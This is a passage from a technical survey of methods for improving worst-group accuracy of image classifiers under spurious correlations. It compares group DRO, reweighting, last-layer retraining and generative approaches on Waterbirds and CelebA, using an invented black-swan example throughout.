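Whether reweighting can match group DRO also depends on convexity. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always gives the group DRO solution, though finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. Such weights may not exist if the loss is non-convex. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, where group DRO finds a compromise with a worst loss of 0.6. Every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a loss of 1.0 on one of the points, because a much lower loss on the other offsets it in the weighted average.

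### Networks that fit every training photograph

Sagawa and colleagues first trained their networks with the usual settings until the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. On Waterbirds, standard training reached an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, it reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

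This happens because a network that fits every training image has almost no training loss left to reweight, which is also why the effect of importance weights fades. If the losses in the worked example were 0.0001 and 0.002, one batch would move the weights only from 0.5 to 0.4998 and 0.5002. The network may also have memorised the blond men in the training set, in which case its loss on them can't be used to predict its errors on new ones.

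On Waterbirds, group DRO with the same settings raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%, though Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods perform similarly. The 17-point gain suggests that the weights had some lasting effect, perhaps from the period before the losses vanished.

Their remedy was stronger regularization, which here means any measure that keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly. They either raised the L2 penalty, to 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, or stopped training after a single pass through the data. The table gives the test accuracy on the worst group.

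| Training settings | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularization made standard training worse. A network that can't fit every photograph gets the lowest average loss by misclassifying the rare ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, standard training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, while group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. *Contextures* (2025) describes reweighting and DRO methods as very prone to overfitting and needing either much stronger regularization than standard training or early stopping.

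Even with the strong penalty, the smallest group in Waterbirds was 15.4 points less accurate in testing than in training, while the gap for the largest group was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term for group size to the loss before looking for the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big\{\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{g}[\ell(\theta)]+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_g$ is the average over the $n_g$ training images of group $g$, and the developer chooses the constant $C$. With $C=2$, the best value on the Waterbirds validation set, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Group DRO then gives extra weight to waterbirds on land until their training loss is about 0.23 lower than that of landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.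 With $C=4$ the correction was too large, and larger groups did worse. On CelebA, where even the smallest group has 1,387 images, the adjustment added only about one point.

### Group DRO against reweighting

Sagawa and colleagues then tuned all three methods over the same range of L2 penalties and used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to decide when to stop training.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
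|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Reweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving the groups equal weight. Reweighting accounts for 24 of the 28 points on Waterbirds and about 36 of the 41 on CelebA. Group DRO adds another 3.4 and 5.6 points, but it also had the advantage of the group-size adjustment. The reported standard deviations for the reweighting and group DRO scores are between 1.1 and 2.8 points, so chance could explain much of the difference between the two methods.

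Idrissi and colleagues tested whether group DRO is needed by comparing it with reweighting and with subsampling, which discards images until every group is as small as the smallest one. Subsampling leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. The researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The first two result columns in the table give worst-group accuracy. The last two give averages or medians over these two image datasets and two text datasets.

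| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Loss of accuracy with only weak regularization | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 9.4 points | 39 |
| Reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 12 points | 33 |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 1.5 points | 5 |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 10.3 points | 39 |

The three methods that use group labels in training do about equally well, given standard deviations of one to three points. Subsampling is the fastest and needs little regularization. It removes most of the images that support the shortcut, so a network can't get a low loss by relying on the background and memorizing a few exceptions. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a similar benefit for a linear classifier when the data contain enough extreme cases. Subsampling might not work as well with ten black swans, because it would leave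 only 40 photographs.

MultiNLI, one of the text datasets, was an exception. Its task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Group DRO reached 78.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 69.6% for the best balancing method. The shortcut in MultiNLI (words such as "never") applies only to a small part of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that complete balancing is too drastic in such cases and that simple balancing may suffice only when a shortcut works for most of the data. In the swan task, the shortcut does work for most of the data.

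The first row of the table is a bigger problem for group DRO. After Idrissi and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and batch size, standard training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, up from 63.7% in the 2019 comparison. This result still depended partly on group labels, because they used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to choose the settings and the stopping point. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points across the four datasets for standard training and 14.9 for group DRO. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training one.

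### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both datasets. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists worst-group scores of 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA for group DRO, compared with 73.2% and 44.6% for standard training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists 90.6% and 89.3% for group DRO, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for standard training.

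In these two comparisons, the tuned one from 2019 and the one by Idrissi and colleagues, group DRO scores between 87% and 91% on Waterbirds, while standard training scores between 63% and 86%. The gain ranges from 2 to 28 points depending on the source, mostly because the score of standard training varies. *Contextures* relays a similar objection from earlier research, that reweighting looked better than standard training only because nobody had tuned standard training enough. The agreement on group DRO is also weaker evidence than it looks, since some tables reuse old results. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) states that it took its group DRO scores from earlier papers and did not retrain the method on any dataset.

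Recent evidence mostly supports the view that balance between groups matters more than the choice of algorithm. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups while keeping the total number of images constant. Retraining a trained network's last layer on held-out images gave a significant gain only when those images had a better balance of groups than the original training images. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness, likewise describes resampling and reweighting as competitive and recommends them because they are fast and have no extra settings to tune.

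Hill and colleagues also tried balancing only the class labels, which doesn't require group labels, but this simple balancing can make performance worse. On CelebA, giving the rarer label more weight led to very poor worst-group accuracy, while discarding images with the more common label did best among the versions of standard training. On Waterbirds, it is discarding images that can substantially hurt performance. A developer would have to try several versions and compare them on a validation set with group labels.

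Equal total weight for each group isn't necessarily the best target either. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a separate weight for each image and reports higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO with fewer group labels. Its weights favour the rare groups but don't give every group the same total. This agrees with the finding from the data allocation experiments that some unbalanced mixes do at least as well as balanced ones.

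### Lower average accuracy

In the tuned comparison on Waterbirds, group DRO lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%, or 35 more errors per 1,000 images with the training set's mix of groups. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common each group is where the classifier is used. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both methods and the other three groups keep their relative proportions, group DRO makes fewer errors overall once waterbirds on land make up more than about 12% of the images, ten times their share of the training set. Below that share, group DRO is preferable only if errors on the rare group are worse than other errors.

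### Choosing and labelling the groups

The group labels in Waterbirds needed no extra annotation because the researchers added the backgrounds themselves. In an ordinary dataset, someone has to decide which attribute matters and record it for every training image, which means 162,770 portraits for a dataset the size of CelebA.

Group DRO can help even when the labelled attribute is not exactly the right one. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which together with hair colour produced 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for standard training.

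Lipstick is closely related to gender, however, and a poorer choice of groups can make results worse. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested group DRO and resampling with 15 different groupings on four datasets. They divided people in their version of CelebA by whether they were smiling, and gender predicted hair colour for 95% of one group and 80% of the other. A network that relied on gender would therefore be less accurate for one of these groups, and a developer who noticed this might train with groups based on smiling, although gender was the cause. Some groupings gave worse results than no correction, and the paper concludes that a difference in accuracy between two groups is not a sufficient reason to train with those groups. In the swan task, a developer might find more errors on swans standing on grass and balance the backgrounds,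 when the errors occur because more of those swans are black.

### Relying on a few dozen pictures

Group DRO guards against changes in the proportions of the groups, but it assumes that each group's training images resemble the ones in use. That is a strong assumption for a group with only 56 training images, such as waterbirds on land. Jo and colleagues tested it on a version of CelebA in which none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses and all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original split to 59.8%, while its average accuracy was still 92.4%.

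Some of that drop may be because men with glasses are harder to classify. But another method by Jo and colleagues reached 72.1% on the same split, so at least 12 points were avoidable. This method extends group DRO by also requiring the right answer under small changes to each image's representation, and it allows larger changes in smaller groups. The maximum change is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, like the 2019 group-size adjustment.

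In a similar test on Waterbirds, a change of species lowered group DRO's score by about two points, but errors in the dataset's labels at first hid the drop. Jo and colleagues trained with only waterfowl among the waterbirds on land and tested with only seabirds. Group DRO scored 91.7%, slightly above its 90.6% on the original split. However, three species of landbird are labeled "waterbird" in the dataset, and with the labels corrected, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original split. Hill and colleagues knew of the errors but kept the standard labels, so scores on the uncorrected version are still in use. Differences of one or two points between methods on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

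A shortage of rare images also affects the choice of settings. The Waterbirds validation set has about 1,200 images and is balanced by background within each kind of bird. If it were as skewed as the training set, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and one error would change the measured accuracy for that group by 7 points. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

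Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods under these harder conditions, with little data and the same strong skew in training and validation. They found that with so few minority images, they could not reliably choose models and settings. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining, and the most consistent one added altered copies of the training images to break the spurious correlation. The comparison is not entirely fair to group DRO, because they applied it to networks that had already learned the shortcut instead of using it from the start. Still, a developer with ten black swans would have a validation set more like their skewed ones than like the balanced one in Waterbirds.

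## Experiments with few or no group labels

Images in an ordinary photo collection might be labelled "swan" or "not a swan", but nobody will have recorded which swans are black unless they suspected in advance that colour mattered. Group DRO needs group labels for every training image. Other methods use other sources of information, such as an earlier network's mistakes or a small set of images with group labels. Several of them still need group labels for the validation images. Labelling these takes less work because there are fewer of them, but someone still has to know which attribute to label.

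### Training on the first network's mistakes

Standard training with strong regularization tends to misclassify the rare photographs, so a network's mistakes can serve as a rough list of them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop after $T$ passes through the data, before it has memorised the exceptions.
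2. Collect the training images it gets wrong in an error set $E$.
3. Train a second network on all the images, counting each image in $E$ $\lambda$ times:

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(y,f(x))+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(y,f(x))$$

If the first network had learned exactly the colour rule from the invented collection, the error set would contain the ten black swans and the ten white birds of other kinds. Setting $\lambda=99$ would then give all four groups equal weight without anyone looking at a bird's colour.

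Real error sets mix minority and majority groups. On Waterbirds, the error set included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but they made up only 19.1% of it. The published ratios imply a set of about 257 images, with 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water, and only 4 of the 3,498 landbirds on land. It probably contains so many waterbirds on water because "waterbird" is the rarer label. Leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups seems to matter more than the particular images.

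Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for standard training. Liu and colleagues used validation images with group labels to choose $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings. On Waterbirds, $T$ worked well between 40 and 60 passes and badly outside that range. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below that of standard training tuned with group labels.

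A small validation set may be enough. Cutting the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size, or 119 images with about 13 waterbirds on land, did not hurt worst-group accuracy. Cutting the set to a twentieth, with about 7 of these birds, lowered it to 76.0%. By that standard, the swan developer would want about a dozen labeled black swans for validation alone, which is more than the whole collection contains.

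Frequently updating the list of difficult images during training worked poorly for two methods. CVaR DRO, which minimizes the average loss on whichever fraction of the images currently has the highest loss, reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the highest-loss fifth of the images kept changing, and waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of it. Just Train Twice also did worse when Liu and colleagues recomputed its error set more often, reaching 77.1% with an update every 10 passes and 88.6% with one every 50. They leave the reason as an open question.

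### Keeping the features and refitting the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, assumes that the network already computes useful features but that its last layer combines them badly. If $h(x)$ is the list of features a network computes from an image, the last layer turns them into a score $w^\top h(x)+b$. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network in the standard way, freeze $h$, discard $w$ and $b$, and fit new values on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. For Waterbirds this set has 133 validation images per group, or 532 in all, which is few compared with the number of features. They therefore add a penalty that sets many weights to zero and average ten fits on different balanced subsets.

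Refitting on a balanced set works perfectly in the Gaussian model of shape and colour. The skewed data affects only the weight on colour, and refitting removes that weight, as full importance weighting does.

With real networks, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both. DFR uses group labels only for the validation images, both to choose a setting and to fit the last layer. The 532 balanced images that were enough to fit the last layer on Waterbirds were far too few to refit the whole network, which gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6%.

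DFR doesn't find unmarked black swans, so someone has to pick the ten out of the 1,000 swan photographs. This might take an afternoon once that person has thought to sort by colour. It may then be best to keep those ten out of the first round of training. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got a worst-group score of 80.7% when they refitted the last layer on training images that the network had already seen, and 89.0% when they removed the minority groups from the first round and used them only for refitting. On Waterbirds the two methods scored about the same (90.2% and 89.9%).

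Without group labels, a developer can still refit the last layer on equal numbers of each class. *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, finds last-layer retraining surprisingly effective without group labels, and attributes a significant part of the gain in some cases to class balancing alone. For networks trained from scratch, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reports that class balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 68.9% on CelebA but left it at about 32% on Waterbirds. Class balancing would have no effect on the invented collection, which already has 1,000 birds of each class.

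### Did standard training learn the right features?

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude from DFR's success that standard training learns sufficient features but weights them wrongly. They also tested this without refitting, by showing trained networks the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images whose background matches the bird | Test birds on land and water | Test birds on grey |
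|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. Its score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This is roughly how the linear model of shape and colour works, and it explains why changing the weights can be enough.

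These networks started from ImageNet, however, and Kirichenko and colleagues' own controls show how much that contributes.

| Network before refitting | Waterbirds, worst group after refitting | CelebA, worst group after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the task | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained on the task only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |

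On CelebA, standard training learned most of the features it needed from the portraits. On Waterbirds, the ImageNet features did nearly as well without any training on the task, while 4,795 pictures were too few to learn the features without ImageNet. The claim that standard training learns the right features therefore depends on having enough data. The invented swan collection is smaller than Waterbirds, so its features would have to come mainly from pretraining.

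A second kind of failure occurs when the shortcut is very easy and has no exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a second picture whose content determined the label. They trained small networks from scratch on images in which the digit matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. When at least 1% of the digits disagreed with the label, refitting could recover the second picture's content almost as well as without the digits. When every digit matched, refitting failed for pictures of cars and trucks. The result was about as good as that of a network trained only on the digits, which reached 61.4% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

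For coats and dresses, refitting worked even with no exceptions, but there too a network trained only on digits did about as well (92.1%). Good accuracy after refitting therefore doesn't prove that the network learned anything about clothes during training. General-purpose detectors of edges and shapes learned from digits may be enough.

Refitting only the last layer also has limits. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, and when texture and shape conflict, they follow shape only 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with the texture removed raised this to 34.0%, but a network trained only on such images reached 81.4%.

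### Splitting the training set into environments

If the features are already adequate, a better first round of training shouldn't help much once the last layer is refitted. ProME, a method from August 2026 designed to improve the first round, provides a test of this.

It builds on invariant learning, which uses images from several known sources, such as hospitals, and penalizes a network for relying on patterns that hold in only some of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, create two such "environments" from a single training set. After five passes of standard training, they average the features of each class to get a typical direction $\mu$ for it. They then compute a margin for every image, which compares its similarity to its own class $y$ with its similarity to the other class $y'$:

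$$s=\cos\bigl(h(x),\mu_y\bigr)-\cos\bigl(h(x),\mu_{y'}\bigr)$$

Wang and colleagues put half the images into a low-margin environment and half into a high-margin one. They then continue training with two penalties. One is $\bigl((r_0-r_1)/2\bigr)^2$, where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the losses in the two halves. The other applies when rescaling the network's scores would reduce the loss in either half. Finally, they save several versions of the network, refit the last layer of each on validation images with group labels, and keep the best.

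The method assumes that the network learns the shortcut first, so that exceptions to it have low margins. In the Waterbirds training set, the reported separation implies that about 95% of the exceptions fall into the low-margin half, but they still make up less than 10% of its roughly 2,400 images. Wang and colleagues put this share at 68%, which must refer to other images, apparently from the test set. In the invented collection, the 20 exceptions could make up at most 2% of their half, so the penalty on its own would do little for ten black swans.

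ProME scored 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, against published DFR scores of 92.9% and 88.3%. It uses group labels for the same purposes as DFR. Its control experiments are consistent with the claim about sufficient features. On Waterbirds, four variants of the first stage had worst-group accuracies between 69.0% and 81.2% before refitting, and between 90.3% and 91.6% after it. The score was 90.7% without the penalties and 90.3% with them. Choosing among several saved networks seems more useful, since it raised the CelebA score from 86.9% with one candidate to between 89.3% and 89.9%.

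Wang and colleagues also refitted the last layer on balanced training images. This scored 73.8% on Waterbirds, where the smallest group has only 56 training images, compared with 92.5% when they used validation images. Kirichenko and colleagues got 90.2% in a similar test. The procedures differ in several details, but the low score suggests that it is risky to reuse a few dozen images that the network may have memorised.

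### Generating more of the rare pictures

An image generator can produce new pictures of black swans instead of copying the same ten. SAGE, published by Luo and colleagues in September 2026, does this without group labels. It computes image features with CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions, and uses them to cluster similar images within each class. It then adapts Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, to associate an invented word with each cluster. A prompt that combines the class name with one of these words produces new images like those in the cluster.

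The procedure merges clusters whose words are nearly equivalent. It then generates as many images as the training set contains, drawing a merged cluster of size $N_k$ with probability

$$P_k=\frac{1/N_k}{\sum_j 1/N_j}$$

If the clusters matched the four groups of the invented collection, black swans would be sampled with a probability of 49.5% and make up 990 of the 2,000 new images, while white swans would make up 10. Each group would then have 1,000 images, including the originals. The 990 new black swans would all depend on ten photographs and on what Stable Diffusion had already learned about swans.

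This only works if the shortcut is prominent in CLIP's features. To check this, Luo and colleagues measure the share of images that have the most common attribute value in their cluster. The share is 98.2% on CelebA, compared with 58% if each class were a single cluster. On Waterbirds it is 93.7%, which is less impressive because single clusters would already give 86%.

SAGE reached 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, up from 73.2% and 44.6% with standard training. Most of the gain comes from its final step, which generates a set with equal numbers of images from each merged cluster and refits the last layer on it, as in DFR. Adding generated images to the training set without this step gave only 77.5% and 49.8%. Refitting on generated images while leaving the original training set unchanged gave up to 88.6% and 82.6%.

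### Modelling what each class looks like

Ordinary classifiers learn the probability of a label given a photograph. A generative classifier learns how likely a photograph is given each label, and picks the label that explains it best. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, a paper by three researchers whose current version dates from December 2025, uses diffusion models for this. These are networks trained to estimate the noise $\epsilon$ that someone has added to an image. To classify a photograph, the program adds noise many times, runs the network once with each label, and compares the average errors:

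$$\hat{y}=\arg\min_y\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\bigl\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\epsilon\bigr\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the photograph with noise of strength $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate. An ordinary classifier can get a low loss from plumage colour and then learns little more from the white swans. A generative classifier has to model the entire picture, including the neck and bill, so it keeps learning about shape even from the white swans.

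The paper uses no group labels, even for choosing settings, and trains every network from scratch. Its generative classifier, a diffusion model, reached 79.4% on the worst group in Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for standard training and 32.9% for Just Train Twice. On CelebA it reached 69.4%, barely above the 68.9% from class balancing. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and the smallest ordinary network has 26 million, but larger ordinary networks did no better than the smallest. Classifying an image requires running the diffusion model so many times that the researchers themselves call the amount of computation impractical.

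A smaller example in the paper shows when the approach should work. The core feature has mean $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the label, and standard deviation $\sigma$. The shortcut is $+B$ or $-B$ and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative method, weights independent features by the difference between the class means divided by the variance within a class. For $\sigma=0.15$, the core feature contributes about $2/0.0225\approx 89$ to the score. The shortcut's means differ by $1.6B$ and its variance is $0.36B^2$, so it contributes about 4.4, too little to outweigh the core feature. For $\sigma=0.6$, the core feature contributes only 5.6, and the two nearly cancel when they disagree. In the experiments, the generative method beat an ordinary linear classifier for $\sigma=0.15$ but did worse for $\sigma=0.6$.

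With ten black swans, colour agrees with the label 99% of the time. By the same calculation, the shortcut contributes about 49, still below 89, so a generative classifier could get black swans right if it measured their shape precisely enough. The skew would remain, though, because black plumage would be evidence against "swan" even in a perfect model of the training photographs.

### Comparing the scores

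The table gives worst-group accuracy. Each method's source also lists a score for standard training, which is included because the starting points differ.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds: standard training | Waterbirds: method | CelebA: standard training | CelebA: method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Validation, for settings | 72.6% | 86.7% | 47.2% | 81.1% |
| Just Train Twice | None for the method | 72.6% | 62.5% | 47.2% | 40.6% |
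| DFR | Validation, for settings and last layer | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| ProME | Validation, for settings and last layer | 74.9% | 93.1% | 46.9% | 89.3% |
| SAGE | None | 73.2% | 89.5% | 44.6% | 85.7% |
| Generative classifier | None | 32.2% | 79.4% | 50.5% | 69.4% |

The generative classifier is the only method that uses no pretraining, so its lower scores don't show that it is worse. SAGE needs no group labels, but it relies on two models trained on huge image collections.

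Luo and colleagues present SAGE as the best method without group labels on both datasets. That is doubtful for CelebA, because Wang and colleagues list XRM, which also needs no group labels, at 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. XRM infers the groups and then applies group DRO.

Some choices are still difficult without group labels. On Waterbirds, SAGE's refitting step scored 84.1% with 8 generated images per cluster word, 88.6% with 12 and 85.9% with 16, and a developer without group-labeled images couldn't tell which setting was best.

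### When the training set has no black swans

If the collection has no black swans, Just Train Twice can't put any in its error set. It might give more weight to sleeping swans with folded necks, which could help the network learn shape better, but nothing in the procedure counteracts the colour rule. If the first network classifies every photograph correctly, the error set is empty and the second round is just standard training. ProME likewise has no exceptions to sort into its low-margin half.

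SAGE can't enlarge a cluster of black swans if the training set has none. Stable Diffusion could probably generate them, but only if someone thought to request them. SAGE did help with an unseen attribute in one test, MetaShift, raising worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 79.1%. The training images show cats on beds and sofas and dogs with benches and bikes, while all the test animals are with shelves, which never appear in training. But shelves are new for both animals and point to neither, whereas black plumage points a classifier that has seen dark coots to the wrong answer.

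The generative classifier gives more weight to consistent features, which becomes a disadvantage here. If colour agrees with the label in every training image, the shortcut in the linear example has no variance within a class, and its weight grows without limit. Real plumage varies with the light, so the effect would be less extreme, but colour would still seem very reliable.

Without black swan images, DFR has nothing to refit on, and so last-layer methods didn't help with unseen attributes in the large comparison by Yang and colleagues. DFR becomes useful if such images become available later. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks without any minority images and got worst-group accuracies of 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. Refitting the last layer with the minority images they had left out raised these to 89.9% and 89.0%, even though the smallest group on Waterbirds had only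 56 images. Those networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which would be a large advantage on the swan task because ImageNet includes hundreds of photographs labelled "black swan".

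## Experiments in which the unusual kind is missing from training

If a collection has no black swans, a developer can't reweight them, copy them or refit a last layer on them. Every method in this section therefore relies on an assumption that doesn't come from the photographs, and the methods differ mainly in what they assume. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used small networks, so they are dated, but a 2025 study revisits one of the main ideas and includes pretrained models.

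### Bears without polar bears

Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (*BREEDS*, 2020) measured how well networks recognise subtypes they have never seen. They grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones, such as "bear", and treated the original classes as subtypes. They randomly assigned half the subtypes of each broad class to the training set and the other half to the test set. Both halves came from the same source, so differences between cameras or websites can't explain a drop in accuracy.

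ImageNet's hierarchy comes from the dictionary WordNet, which groups words by meaning, so umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings". Santurkar and colleagues rearranged the hierarchy by hand so that members of a group look alike, then built four tasks from it. One of these, LIVING-17, has 17 kinds of animal. Its training bears are sloth bears and American black bears, and its test bears are polar bears and brown bears. A polar bear is a fairly good stand-in for a black swan because it has a familiar build and an unfamiliar colour. The training set also contains Arctic foxes, so a network that relies on coat colour would mistake a polar bear for a fox.

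The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 after standard training. For the last column, the researchers retrained the last layer on images of the subtypes missing from the original training data.

| Task | Subtypes per class, training and test | Seen subtypes | Unseen subtypes | Unseen subtypes after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 (such as "bird", "furniture") | 10 and 10 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
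| ENTITY-30 (such as "insect", "fruit") | 4 and 4 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| LIVING-17 | 2 and 2 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| NON-LIVING-26 (such as "boat", "hat") | 2 and 2 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy was between 29 and 46 percentage points lower on unseen subtypes than on seen ones. The networks still did far better than chance, which is about 6% with 17 classes, so much of what they learned about black bears applies to other bears. Networks that were more accurate on seen subtypes also kept a larger share of their accuracy on unseen ones. Accuracy fell further when the researchers chose test subtypes that were only distantly related to the training ones, instead of splitting the subtypes at random.

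Refitting the last layer recovered more than half of the loss, but only with photographs of the missing subtypes. (The researchers also chose the learning rate for refitting by its test accuracy, which flatters the result a little.)

To check that the tasks were fair, Santurkar and colleagues gave them to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw 20 photographs from each of two unnamed broad classes, then sorted 12 new photographs between them. People did almost as well on unseen subtypes as on seen ones, and on ENTITY-30 and LIVING-17 the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choices, the best network was more accurate than people on seen subtypes but less accurate on unseen ones.

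The researchers left out the names so that people would judge by the pictures alone. But anyone who looks at 20 black bears will recognize them as bears, and will already know about polar bears. The human result therefore shows that the answer is obvious to someone with ordinary knowledge of animals, not that 20 photographs are enough to learn it.

### Changing the colours during training

A developer who believes that plumage colour is irrelevant can build that belief into the training set through data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the photographs with the labels unchanged. Suppose the collection has 1,000 white swans and 1,000 dark birds of other kinds. If the developer traces the birds' outlines and repaints half the swans black and half the other birds white, each combination of colour and label has 500 pictures, so colour carries no information about the label.

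The ready-made colour changes in most training software would not achieve this. A common one shifts the hue, turning red into green or blue. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, describe a hue shift as a rotation of the red, green and blue values around the line on which all three are equal. White, grey and black lie on that line, so the rotation doesn't change them, and a white swan stays white. Converting the photographs to greyscale doesn't help either, because a white swan still looks different from a black one.

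Changing the brightness comes closer, but it usually affects the whole picture. If white plumage has a brightness of 1.0 and a coot 0.1, multiplying everything by 0.6 gives 0.6 and 0.06, so the swan is still ten times brighter. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, similarly warns that training on pictures rotated by up to 10° may not prepare a network for larger angles. For the swan task, the alteration has to be as drastic as the difference between the two kinds of swan. Inverting the brightness of some photographs would achieve this, but it would also turn coots white and night skies pale.

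#### When colour defines the class

The same alterations reduce accuracy if the label depends on colour. Lengyel and colleagues tested an extreme case in which a network had to identify both a handwritten digit and its colour, which was red, green or blue. Some of the 30 resulting classes had far fewer of the 1,514 training images than others. A standard network reached 71.6% accuracy, compared with 24.2% for a network that received only greyscale images and 29.4% for one that discarded colour in its last stage. If the three colours were equally common in the test set, a network that identified every digit correctly but guessed the colour would get 33%.

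Their own design reached 91.4%. It applies each shape detector in three versions, with the hue rotated by 120° each time, and records which version responded. The network can then apply what it learns about the shape of a red 7 to a blue 7 without losing the colour. This suits a rare colour, but the published version works only on hue. A network with this design could also still learn that dark birds are not swans, because its later layers still have the colour information.

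Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, measured both the benefit and the harm of strong colour changes in one experiment. They used self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns, without labels, to produce the same features for two altered copies of a photograph. If the copies keep their colours, the network can match them by colour and needn't learn much about shape. Strong colour changes prevent this, but also teach the network to ignore colour.

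The researchers pretrained a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs of 100 kinds of objects and animals. They then trained a final layer on labeled images, once for CIFAR-100 and once for Flowers-102, which covers 102 kinds of flower.
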